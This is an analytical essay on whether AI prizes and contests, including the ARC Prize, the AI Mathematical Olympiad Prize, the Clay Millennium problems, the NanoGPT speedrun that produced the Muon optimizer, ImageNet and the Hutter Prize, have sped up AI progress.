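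ARC-AGI-3 provided an accidental test of whether progress on the older ARC puzzles carries over to other tasks. By March 2026, systems built on frontier models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-2, but the best frontier model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3's games. The test was harsh because the official software discarded the models' earlier reasoning, but even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public set in July. These results count against the idea that working to raise ARC scores had produced broadly useful abilities by that spring.

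Comparing ARC with benchmarks that offer no prize would also help. But a faster rise in ARC scores would be hard to interpret, because a famous prize gives laboratories a reason to train specifically on that benchmark.

The foundation could run a cleaner experiment with ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in early 2027 with tasks that require inventing new ideas. It could divide the tasks into families, choose half the families at random and offer prize money only for those. If frontier models then improved sooner on the prize families and also did better on an unrelated test, that would be real evidence of acceleration. The English farm shows came close to this design in the 1850s, when a fixed rotation decided which machines could win prizes each year.

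## Mathematics contests and famous unsolved problems

AI companies have pursued several mathematical targets for which sponsors had already offered prize money, but they have usually been unable or unwilling to collect it. This makes it a little easier than in the ARC contest to distinguish the incentive of money from that of prestige.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The trading firm XTX Markets launched the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize in November 2023. Half of the money is a grand prize for the first AI model to reach gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems over two days. The University of Oxford announced that the winning model must be "publicly-shared", and the organisers require it to compete in a contest they have approved.

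The other half funds progress rounds on Kaggle, each with 50 problems. Teams must publish their code, methods, data and model parameters to collect any money. In the first round, the AIMO Prize organisers set aside $253,952 for the top five teams and kept the rest of a $1.048 million pool for the first team to solve 47 problems. No team came close, so the unclaimed prize rolled over. By the third round it had doubled to $1,589,248, according to the forum post *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025).

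The table sets the contest's scores beside the companies' olympiad results. The problems differ, so the two columns show only roughly who was ahead.

| Date | Best AIMO entry, out of 50 | AI companies on IMO problems |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 29 (Numina, first round) | Silver-medal level (Google DeepMind) |
| July 2025 | – | Gold-medal level (OpenAI and Google) |
| December 2025 | 38 (third round, still running) | – |
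| 2026 | 46 (third-round winner) | 100% in July (Huawei and Xiaohongshu) |

Numina's team won $131,072 and beat 1,160 others, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports that a team from the company won the second round. The scores of 29 and 46 come from Wizwand, a site that compiles benchmark results automatically, so they are less certain than the others. If 46 is right, the third-round winner missed the jackpot by one problem. That is hard to reconcile with NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), which reports that the contest awarded over $2.5 million that year to a field of more than 4,000 teams. NII, a Japanese research institute, may have counted the money on offer rather than the money awarded.

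The $5 million grand prize still appears to be unclaimed. OpenAI and Google could not have won it with their 2025 systems because neither company had released its model. Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported perfect scores on the olympiad's questions, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), but scores from outside an approved contest do not qualify for the prize. A free model may already be good enough. Cline, which makes coding software, described a very cheap gold-medal-level run by a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that gives its models away.

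In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) organisers opened a contest in which experts grade proofs for six olympiad-style problems. This is much closer to the real olympiad than the earlier rounds, which checked only final answers. Entrants must build on one of three families of fully open models, whose makers also publish their training data. These models are well behind the best commercial ones, so a win would probably teach frontier laboratories little about improving their own.

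There is no sign that the laboratories built their olympiad systems on contest entries. OpenAI describes its 2025 system, which scored 35 out of 42, as a general-purpose reasoning model, and The Decoder reports that the company did not train its contest systems specifically for each competition. DeepMind's silver came in the same month as Numina's prize and eight months after XTX Markets announced the contest, so DeepMind had probably started work before the announcement. Contestants, however, relied on free models from large companies, and the third round capped entries at roughly the size of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

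OpenAI could have collected the $5 million only by giving away a model that it hoped would earn far more. Its choice resembles that of the English inventors who preferred patents to prizes. It shows that the prize was too small for what the sponsor wanted in return, not that laboratories don't care about cash. The olympiad results are better evidence about prestige, since several companies tried for a medal standard that would bring them no prize money.

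### A million dollars since 2000

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. A solver must publish the solution, wait at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The institute has awarded the prize once, in 2010, to Grigori Perelman for proving the Poincaré conjecture, but he turned it down. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he had built on.

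The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says the prizes were meant to show the public that mathematics is full of open problems, stress the value of working on the hardest ones, and recognise historic achievements. The institute does not describe the prize money mainly as a way to get solutions sooner. The Millennium Prize is an inducement prize in form, but the institute meant it to work partly like a medal.

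AI systems have now solved two more of the problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can, by forming a singularity in finite time.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted the proof.

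Alpöge shares credit for the proof with Claude. The proof builds on an argument by Stepanov that settles a simpler version of the hypothesis. Alpöge says he found a promising way to combine two ideas in a toy setting and steered the search towards a similar setting for the real problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and suggested a crucial step in the construction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his timeline, which begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends on 16 November. Publication by a rival laboratory therefore seems to have helped, although no contest rule required it.

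### Money, fame and rivalry

In his statement, Alpöge writes at length about the beauty of number theory, calls the hypothesis "a principal guiding light" and hopes that others will enjoy the mathematics. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that the problem had drawn him since he was a student. As of 6 December he had not said whether he would claim the $1 million, and the institute had not decided who should get it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026). Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said that mathematicians care more about beauty and fair credit than about money. People tend to give flattering accounts of their own motives, and a prize sponsor's view of mathematicians isn't independent evidence either. But the timing and the costs also suggest that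 the prize money was not the main motive.

The Clay prize had stayed at $1 million per problem for 26 years when two of the problems were solved within eleven weeks. A constant prize can't explain that sudden change, and inflation had reduced its value since 2000. The obvious change in 2026 was that the models had become better at mathematics.

OpenAI's effort also made no sense as a way to win money. The company had its agents attempt all six open Millennium problems, worth $6 million in total. Daily Baltic cites an estimate that computing and electricity for the Navier–Stokes work alone cost at least $10 million. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said of the six problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). The company said it would not claim the prize and had released the result to report on its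 AI's progress.

Still, the institute clearly influenced what OpenAI worked on. The company says it chose "all open Millennium Prize problems and a few other high-impact problems", so it used a prize sponsor's list as a ready-made test. The Riemann hypothesis would have been on any such list, because it had been famous for 141 years before the institute offered a prize for it. Navier–Stokes probably owes more of its fame to the institute. A sponsor can apparently influence what a frontier laboratory works on by choosing problems well, even if the laboratory ignores the money.

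Rivalry was the immediate trigger for OpenAI's attempt. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked for almost a year on closely related problems. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumours and a leap in an internal model's performance encouraged it to launch its own attempt. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, summarises Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about the pair's work had reached it. OpenAI offered to have Buckmaster write a paper on its result but would not include Alpöge, because he worked for a competitor. OpenAI says its staff and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was public, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

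The rivalry may have brought the solution forward. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, 73 days after OpenAI's announcement. If they would have finished on that date without OpenAI's effort, that effort brought the solution forward by about ten weeks. The figure could be higher if they learned from OpenAI's proof, or lower if they slowed down after OpenAI finished first.

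But those ten weeks are a gain for mathematics, and a theorem that arrives early does not mean that AI capability arrived early. OpenAI already had the model when it chose the problem. The model had been in training since late August, and its agents, with as many as 10,000 running at once, reached the proof about 88 hours after the company launched them. Solving the problem showed how capable the model already was. A theorem could speed up AI if the laboratory learned something from the attempt that it then used in training, or if the prospect of such a result had led it to invest more in mathematical reasoning beforehand. Neither company has described either of these happening.

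Anthropic had a similar experience. Earlier in 2026 an employee, Jarred Sumner, asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reports that the attempt unintentionally produced a new result about Riemann's zeta function, which is at the centre of the hypothesis. The paper names Claude as its author and credits Sumner with posing the problem. Sumner seems to have acted out of curiosity, and his request didn't need a sponsor.

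People disagree about how far the abilities behind these proofs extend to the rest of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to anything with a definite test, including the improvement of AI itself. Williams thinks this is possible, but also that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. If Yudkowsky is right, laboratories that compete on famous theorems are building something that speeds up AI research. But they might have built just as much of it without the theorems to aim at, because mathematical skill also helps models with programming, which customers pay for.

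### The medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They object to companies using these problems as a benchmark, a practice they call "detrimental to the science of mathematics".

The medallists argue that famous problems used to be good landmarks because nobody could solve one without new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the solution, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Solving the problem was therefore a proxy for understanding, but they say AI produces the answer without the insight or the simplification. They also object to companies announcing results before anyone has written them up properly or credited earlier work. The Riemann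 proof, which came ten weeks later, fits their description fairly well because it was a vast computer file with no conventional paper.

More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks that the objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians have already accepted computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb, and that a community can work through an AI's proof in the same way. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about unreadable proofs, but it does less to address the complaint that companies announce results before the community has had a chance to read them.

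The companies' most concrete response was to fund mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. In October, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation put together $15 million in funding and resources for them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI's share was $5 million, about half the estimated cost of its Navier–Stokes run. But the companies did not slow down. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once that same month.

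The declaration is good evidence that famous problems influence what laboratories work on, because the signatories know their field and OpenAI's own account of how it chose its targets supports them. It is much weaker evidence about speed. Mathematicians can see which problems a company announces but not whether pursuing them changed how it trains its models, and the signatories don't claim to know this. They also don't oppose every contest. Terence Tao, one of the 25, had joined the advisory committee that the AIMO Prize (2024) organisers announced two years earlier. Timothy Gowers, another medallist on the committee, decided not to sign.

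The 706 results also complicate the idea that fame explains the companies' choices, since few of those problems were probably famous outside their specialities. Laboratories may like mathematics largely because a computer can check a proof, which makes it convenient for testing and training models. If so, the best-known problems would attract extra attention without being the main reason for the work.

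Fame is also worth money to a company. Anthropic hoped for a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion, so if the Riemann proof raised investors' estimate of the company's value by 0.1%, it was worth $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the $1 million Clay prize. Nobody has shown that the proof had this effect, but a laboratory would have picked the same problem whether it wanted prestige or revenue.

The effects of prize money and fame can't be separated for the Clay problems either, because the institute offered prizes for problems that were already famous and made them more so. A fairer test would compare them with famous problems that the institute left off its list, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If laboratories had used as much computing on Goldbach as on the Clay problems, neither the prize money nor the list would have mattered much. Only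 the laboratories have records of that computing, and even they would struggle to tell whether a problem got less because it had no prize or because it looked harder.

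## Contest methods that large training runs adopted

As far as outsiders can tell, no laboratory has trained a large model with a method from an ARC or olympiad entrant. Several have trained large models with Muon, an optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest with no prize money. Muon set a speedrun record in October 2024, and nine months later the Chinese company Moonshot AI described a trillion-parameter model that it had trained with a modified version. This is the best evidence that a cheap contest can affect very large training runs, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of prize money.

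### A race to train a small model

The speedrun grew out of code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a network on web text until its loss falls to 3.28, and the fastest run holds the record. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27 would have a loss of 3.28.

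The record table in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, starts with Karpathy's 45 minutes in May 2024. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, cut the time to 31.4 minutes in June, mainly by tuning. Muon, which the table credits to Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein, cut it to 24.9 minutes on 4 October, and improvements to Muon cut it to 22.3 minutes a week later. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, a 25-minute run costs about $10, so a student can afford to test an idea.

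The contest also gave people a reason to believe the result. Papers on new optimizers often compare them with a badly tuned version of AdamW, the standard method. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that changing one setting in a widely used AdamW recipe could double its speed on a small model. A new method could therefore look twice as fast without being any better. In the speedrun, a new method has to beat a record that rivals have already tuned. Muon takes slightly longer per step than AdamW, so anyone who could make AdamW learn as much per step could have taken the record by switching back. The next 12 records, set by seven researchers, all used Muon.

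It is less clear that the contest caused Muon's invention. Jordan already worked on fast training and held speed records for image recognition, so he would probably have tried new optimizers anyway. But the contest brought him help. One person showed that Muon worked better when it handled certain matrices separately, others made its main calculation more efficient, and another paid for most of the computing in the larger tests.

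### What Muon does differently

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights. During training, the computer runs the network on a batch of text and calculates the gradient, which indicates how the loss would change if each weight went up or down a little. The optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. A better optimizer reaches the same loss with less text and therefore less computing.

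For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight whose gradients are usually large therefore doesn't get a proportionally larger change.

Muon works on whole matrices of weights. It also keeps a running average of gradients, *M*, but then looks at the directions in which *M* would change the matrix. Any such matrix can be written as

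*M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ,

where *U* and *V* contain the directions and Σ contains the strength of each. Muon replaces *M* with approximately *UV*ᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. If *M* has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, an update proportional to *M* would move the weights 100 times as far in the first. Muon moves them about equally far in both. The usual explanation is that a few strong directions dominate ordinary updates and drown out rarer ones that the network also needs to learn.

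Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would be slow, so Muon scales *M* down and repeatedly applies a polynomial that pushes every strength towards 1. A simple example is 2*x* − 1.5*x*³ + 0.5*x*⁵. It raises a strength of 0.5 to 0.83 in one round and to almost exactly 1 in the next, while a strength of 0.1 takes about five rounds to get that close. These steps need only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly.

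### From a small model to a trillion parameters

Muon needed changes to work at scale. Four months after the October record, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that Muon's advantage shrank when Moonshot's researchers trained larger models on more text. Some weights kept growing until the computer could no longer store them precisely. Liu and colleagues fixed this with weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

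The size of Muon's updates also depended on a matrix's shape. For a matrix with *A* rows and *B* columns, the typical change to a weight was proportional to 1/√max(*A*, *B*), so large matrices learned too slowly and small ones could become unstable. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2√max(*A*, *B*), which cancelled the effect and made the updates about as large as AdamW's. Developers could then reuse settings tuned for AdamW. Moonshot also had to write a version for large clusters, which normally split a matrix across many chips, because Muon needs the whole matrix at once.

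In tests on five models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, the Muon optimizer reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the compute. Moonshot then trained two otherwise identical 16-billion-parameter models, one with Muon and one with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon model scored 37.2 against 29.3 on a programming test and 19.8 against 16.1 on a mathematics test. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge, and the AdamW model scored higher on one reasoning test.

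The trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2, needed another fix. Language models use attention scores to set how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a 53-billion-parameter trial with Muon, some of these scores passed 1,000, which can ruin a training run. Moonshot checked the scores after each step and shrank the weights that produced any score above 100. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the full run then covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss.

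Moonshot deserves much of the credit for this, but it also had two lucky advantages that other developers could not count on. *Dion3* (2026) points out that the training software of the time happened to store matrices in a way that suited Muon, and that K2's design kept most of its matrices small.

DeepSeek credits Muon with faster and more stable training of its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) reports that the model uses Muon for most of its weight matrices but keeps AdamW for some parts, such as the layers that read tokens in and predict the next one. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, uses a variant called Per-Head Muon, according to the research notes *Kimi K3*. PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, now includes Muon with Moonshot's scaling as an option.

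All of these models come from Chinese companies that release their weights and are some months behind the leading American laboratories. OpenAI (which later hired Jordan), Anthropic and Google do not publish their training recipes. They may use Muon, something similar or something better. The contest's documented influence is therefore on models near the frontier, and any effect on the frontier itself is guesswork.

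### Later comparisons

Moonshot's figure of 52% means AdamW needed 1.9 times as much computing as Muon. Most later estimates are lower. Wen and colleagues tuned 11 optimizers with unusual care and found that the best, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They also trained the larger models on more text per parameter than Moonshot did.

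If the advantage kept shrinking at that rate, it would be gone long before models reached a trillion parameters. But the decline may come from poor settings for the larger models. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), the advantage also faded under standard settings, but it held at about 1.4 times when the researchers adjusted the settings systematically for size. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), Muon saved a factor of 1.55, and the gap showed no sign of closing as computing increased.

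Moonshot's own results hint at a smaller saving for large models. Liu and colleagues fitted these curves, where *C* is the computing used in training:

Muon: loss = 2.506 × *C*^−0.052

AdamW: loss = 2.608 × *C*^−0.054

AdamW's loss falls slightly faster as *C* grows. Extending the curves to a run the size of K2's gives a saving of about 1.4 times instead of 1.9. This is only a rough estimate, because K2 used thousands of times more compute than the largest test, and rounding in the exponents alone could put it anywhere from 1.2 to 1.7.

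Tests on larger models also favour Muon, though they don't yield a single figure for the saving. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs at NVIDIA on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on the 72-billion-parameter model even with twice as much text in each batch. Larger batches mean fewer steps, so a company with enough chips could finish training sooner, which matters more for acceleration than a lower bill does. The finished Muon model averaged higher than the AdamW model on programming tests (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

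Muon's extra calculation matters mostly in small runs. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that the reference version of Muon took up more than half of the training time, and that AdamW beat Muon on small language models in wall-clock time. On a model the size of Kimi K2, NVIDIA's figures imply that switching from AdamW to Muon slows training by only about 2%.

Later improvements to Muon may need the same scepticism as other new optimizers. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) retested a variant that seemed to save a factor of 1.52 over ordinary Muon, and the saving fell to 1.03 once both had suitable settings. This doesn't reduce Muon's lead over AdamW, but it gives good reason to distrust the largest estimates of that lead. A factor of 1.4 seems a reasonable best guess, with 1.1 and 1.9 still possible.

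### What the saving is worth in time

If developers normally become three times as efficient each year (*k* = 3), a 1.4-fold saving equals ln(1.4)/ln(3) years of progress, or 3.7 months.

That is too generous for a modern laboratory, because Muon mainly helps with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Moonshot found no significant benefit from using Muon to fine-tune a model pretrained with AdamW, and laboratories now spend heavily on later stages of training too. If pretraining takes half of the computing and Muon makes that half 1.4 times as efficient, the total falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/1.4 = 0.86, so training as a whole becomes only 1.17 times as efficient.

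| Saving in pretraining | Months gained, *k* = 3 | Months gained, *k* = 9 | Months gained, *k* = 3, pretraining half of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.4 times | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1.55 times | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 1.9 times | 7.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The time gained also can't exceed the time someone else would have needed to find an equally good method, and there are strong signs that others were close. In 2015, researchers had tried making all directions equally strong on other kinds of network. Khona and colleagues note that Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, reduces to Muon's basic update when its running averages are removed. In 2022, another group tested a method very similar to Muon, but it lost to a well-tuned older optimizer. Bernstein and Laker Newhouse recommended the fast polynomial calculation in a September 2024 paper, weeks before the Muon record.

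Rival methods were also available. Two months before Muon appeared, AlgoPerf, a separate competition for training methods, announced results in which optimizers that work on whole matrices also beat AdamW. SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo released in September 2024, did slightly better than Muon in NVIDIA's tests. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa et al., 2026) reports that setting the strengths at random, or even inverting them, works just as well as making them equal. If so, researchers could have found many substitutes for Muon.

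But a possible substitute was not necessarily ready for a trillion-parameter run. SOAP uses much more memory than AdamW, while Muon uses less. The standard version of SOAP also broke down when NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model with large batches, and Khona and colleagues published their fix only in July 2026. The nine-year wait after 2015 also suggests that a good idea can go unused until someone demonstrates it on a task people care about, although few people were training large language models for most of that time.

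Muon probably put its users about two to seven weeks ahead of where they would otherwise have been. Without it, developers would probably have had something about as good within a year, and part of the gain well before that. The upper estimate of the lead is 1.7 months. It falls to about two weeks if progress is faster (*k* = 9) and rival methods would have supplied half of the saving anyway.

For the frontier, that range should be discounted further, because the leading laboratories may have ignored Muon or already had an equivalent. If there is a one-in-three chance that Muon made a difference to them, the average gain is between five and seventeen days. These inputs are guesses, and the true effect on the frontier could easily be zero. But the speedrun paid its contestants nothing, and even five days is over a hundred times the 55 minutes that a $2 million purse could buy through extra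 research spending.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

Prize money also had little to do with the most famous contest result in modern AI. From 2010 the ImageNet challenge gave researchers 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and tested their programs on new photographs. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and the result counted as an error only if all five were wrong. The best error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto cut it to 15.3% with a neural network now known as AlexNet. The runner-up, which used more traditional methods, had 26.2%.

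Almost all of the Toronto team's methods already existed. Researchers had used convolutional networks, which look for the same small pattern all over an image, since the 1980s. Others had trained neural networks on graphics chips, and a Swiss group had combined the two methods to win a contest for recognising traffic signs in 2011. The Toronto team added newer techniques, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, and trained its network on two consumer graphics cards for about a week.

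The victory changed what other people worked on. Most computer-vision researchers had doubted that neural networks could handle large collections of ordinary photographs, and a paper from neural-network enthusiasts might not have persuaded them. A lead of 11 percentage points on hidden test images was much harder to dismiss, because the competing specialists had every reason to tune their own methods well. Within two years, nearly all the leading entries used deep convolutional networks.

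It is unclear how much this sped up the arrival of deep learning. Graphics chips were getting faster, and the traffic-sign result shows that at least one other group was close, so a comparable result would probably have come within a year or two. The dataset probably mattered more than the contest, since earlier collections were too small to show what a large network could do. Still, the contest let everyone see at once that one approach performed far better than the others.

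Another widely adopted method came from ImageNet in 2015, when Microsoft researchers won with a very deep network whose layers each add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. Transformers, the networks behind nearly every large language model, now use these residual connections. These winners, too, had other reasons to do the work, since their employer wanted better image recognition.

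### The Hutter Prize

The Hutter Prize has not been a great success at producing useful methods, which suggests that contests don't naturally produce them. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter launched it in 2006 to reward better compression of text from Wikipedia, on the theory that a program must understand text to compress it well. He raised the purse from €50,000 to €500,000 in 2020, and winners receive a share proportional to their improvement.

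Hutter chose the goal well. A program that gives the next symbol a probability *p* can store that symbol in about −log₂ *p* bits, so raising the probability from 1 in 8 to 1 in 2 cuts the storage from three bits to one. Better prediction therefore means a smaller file. Apart from the units, developers minimise the same quantity when they pretrain a language model. He set this goal 12 years before OpenAI released its first GPT.

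Yet the prize played no visible part in the rise of language models. Its winners mostly refined an existing family of programs that blend the predictions of many small, specialised models. The transformer came from Google researchers working on translation.

The rules explain much of this. Entries must run on a single processor core with limited memory and no graphics chip, and the size of the decompression program counts towards the total. A language model with 100 gigabytes of weights can't compete at compressing one gigabyte of text, however well it predicts. The rules suit Hutter's purpose, because otherwise an entrant could hide Wikipedia inside the program. But they also ruled out the approach that worked, training a very large network on far more text.

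The speedrun's rules happened to suit large training runs much better. Its contestants use the same chips and the same kinds of network and text as the laboratories, and they compete on training speed, which laboratories pay for. The transfer was still imperfect, and Moonshot had to make fixes. But an engineer at a large company could see why a faster speedrun might matter, and would find very little to use in a slightly smaller Wikipedia file.

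### The contests nobody remembers

People discuss Muon and AlexNet because they succeeded, which makes them a poor sample of what contests produce. Muon is an exception even within the speedrun. The record fell from 45 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds by October 2025, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists more than a dozen methods that contributed. Several, such as rotary embeddings, came from outside research, so contestants borrowed ideas as well as supplying them. Many of the latest improvements had been published only in the contest's code.

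Optimizer research as a whole has a similar record. Wen and colleagues list ten recent methods whose inventors claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 3 times over AdamW, and in 2025 the only notable use they found in a large training run was Moonshot's. Judging optimizer research by Muon alone would therefore be misleading. Most of the ten methods came from papers, not contests, so the list doesn't show how often contests fail.

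A method's popularity among contestants is also weak evidence of a wider effect. In Parameter Golf, a later contest, 623 of the 736 entries that named an optimizer used Muon or a related optimizer, according to *The Muon Optimizer*. But contestants copy what won last time, and most of their entries will never influence anything outside the contest.

Suppose 200 AI contests finish in a year and only one produces a method that brings the frontier forward, by two weeks. Someone who studied only that contest would think contests were worth two weeks each, but the average is less than two hours. A sponsor who could recognise promising contests in advance would do better than average, and the contrast between the speedrun and the Hutter Prize suggests that this is partly possible. But two contests are very few to learn from, and it is easy to find reasons for success afterwards.

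Some successes are missing from the sample too, because laboratories can use a contestant's trick without announcing it. This bias is probably smaller, since such use can become known when engineers change jobs or when open models come with technical reports, but nobody has measured either bias.

Cheap contests may also produce fewer distinctive results as AI systems take part. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 AI models made 153 unsupervised attempts at the speedrun's optimizer track. Prime Intellect found that the agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. A laboratory with enough agents could therefore soon find a contestant's well-chosen settings itself, but it might still benefit from a new idea like Muon.

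A fairer test would pick the contests before anyone knew the results. Researchers could take every competition at a major machine-learning conference in one year, record the winning methods, and check five years later which of them appear in the technical reports of large models. Reports on open models now include enough detail to make this feasible. The test would show sponsors how often winning methods are adopted, which a collection of success stories cannot do.

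## Effects on attention, careers and hiring

A contest could speed up AI by changing who works on it or what established researchers work on, even if it never produces a technique like Muon. The ARC Prize shows that a contest can attract a lot of interest. There is much less evidence that contests increase the total amount of research, and very little that they bring people to frontier laboratories who would not otherwise have worked there.

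### Who entered the ARC Prize

The number of ARC Prize teams hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, then grew almost sixfold in 2026. The number of papers grew nearly eightfold. The table combines the early counts in ARC Prize's history with results reported by ARC Prize (2024), Chollet and colleagues and, for 2026, the journalist Hamza Faisal.

| Year | Teams | Entries | Papers | Prize pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
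| 2022 | 118 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | over 265 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 1,430 | 17,789 | 47 | over $1 million |
| 2025 | 1,455 | 15,154 | 90 | over $725,000 |
| 2026 | 8,466 | 98,208 | 708 | $2 million |

Several things changed at once in 2026. There were two Kaggle competitions instead of one, and a team that entered both, as Tufa Labs did, may be counted twice. The prize pool was larger. It was also the last year for ARC-AGI-2, so ARC Prize promised that competition's grand prize to the top-scoring team, whatever its score. Coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) had made it much easier to enter. The money probably wasn't the whole explanation, because the pool shrank by more than a quarter in 2025 without driving teams away.

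The number of entries is a better measure of interest than of research. One of the top three agents in the first mid-season round of 2026 was adapted from the official template, and ARC Prize notes that the agent's best run had the author's additions switched off. A beginner who submits a template unchanged counts as a team, just like someone who works on the puzzles for a year. If the average team spent 10 hours, the 2026 contest took up about 42 working years, and if it spent 200 hours, the total was nearly 850. Nobody has published the true figure, and even 850 years of work would not increase the total effort going into AI research if the entrants would otherwise have spent the time on other AI projects.

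Papers are a better sign of effort than Kaggle entries, since most take longer to produce. But a paper count also doesn't show whether the effort is new or was moved from other work. When scientific topics grew after a prize, more than half of the newcomers had already been publishing on other topics.

### The argument that AI is short of ideas

François Chollet and his co-founder Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in June 2024 because they thought AI research had become too uniform. Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast that large language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He thought progress had been faster around 2015 because researchers explored more directions, even though perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI. He also estimated that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by starting the rush into language models and ending the custom of publishing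 frontier research.

Knoop, who also co-founded the software company Zapier, agreed that secrecy made new ideas less likely. A year later, ARC Prize (2025) quoted his summary of the argument, "We are idea-constrained for AGI."

Chollet said that benchmarks usually become popular after one group makes a breakthrough and others try to beat it. ARC was too hard for anyone to make that early breakthrough, so most researchers ignored it. Knoop spent a year asking people in AI about ARC and found that very few had heard of it. Their case for a prize is that it can attract the attention that an early breakthrough normally would. Chollet hopes that when researchers see puzzles that children can solve but language models can't, they will wonder why and try something different.

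Knoop is himself an example of this. He tried the puzzles, found them easy and was "nerd-sniped", slang for being unable to resist an interesting problem. He had already given up an executive job at Zapier to study AI, and he worked on ARC at night and on weekends. There was no million-dollar prize yet, so it was the benchmark that attracted him.

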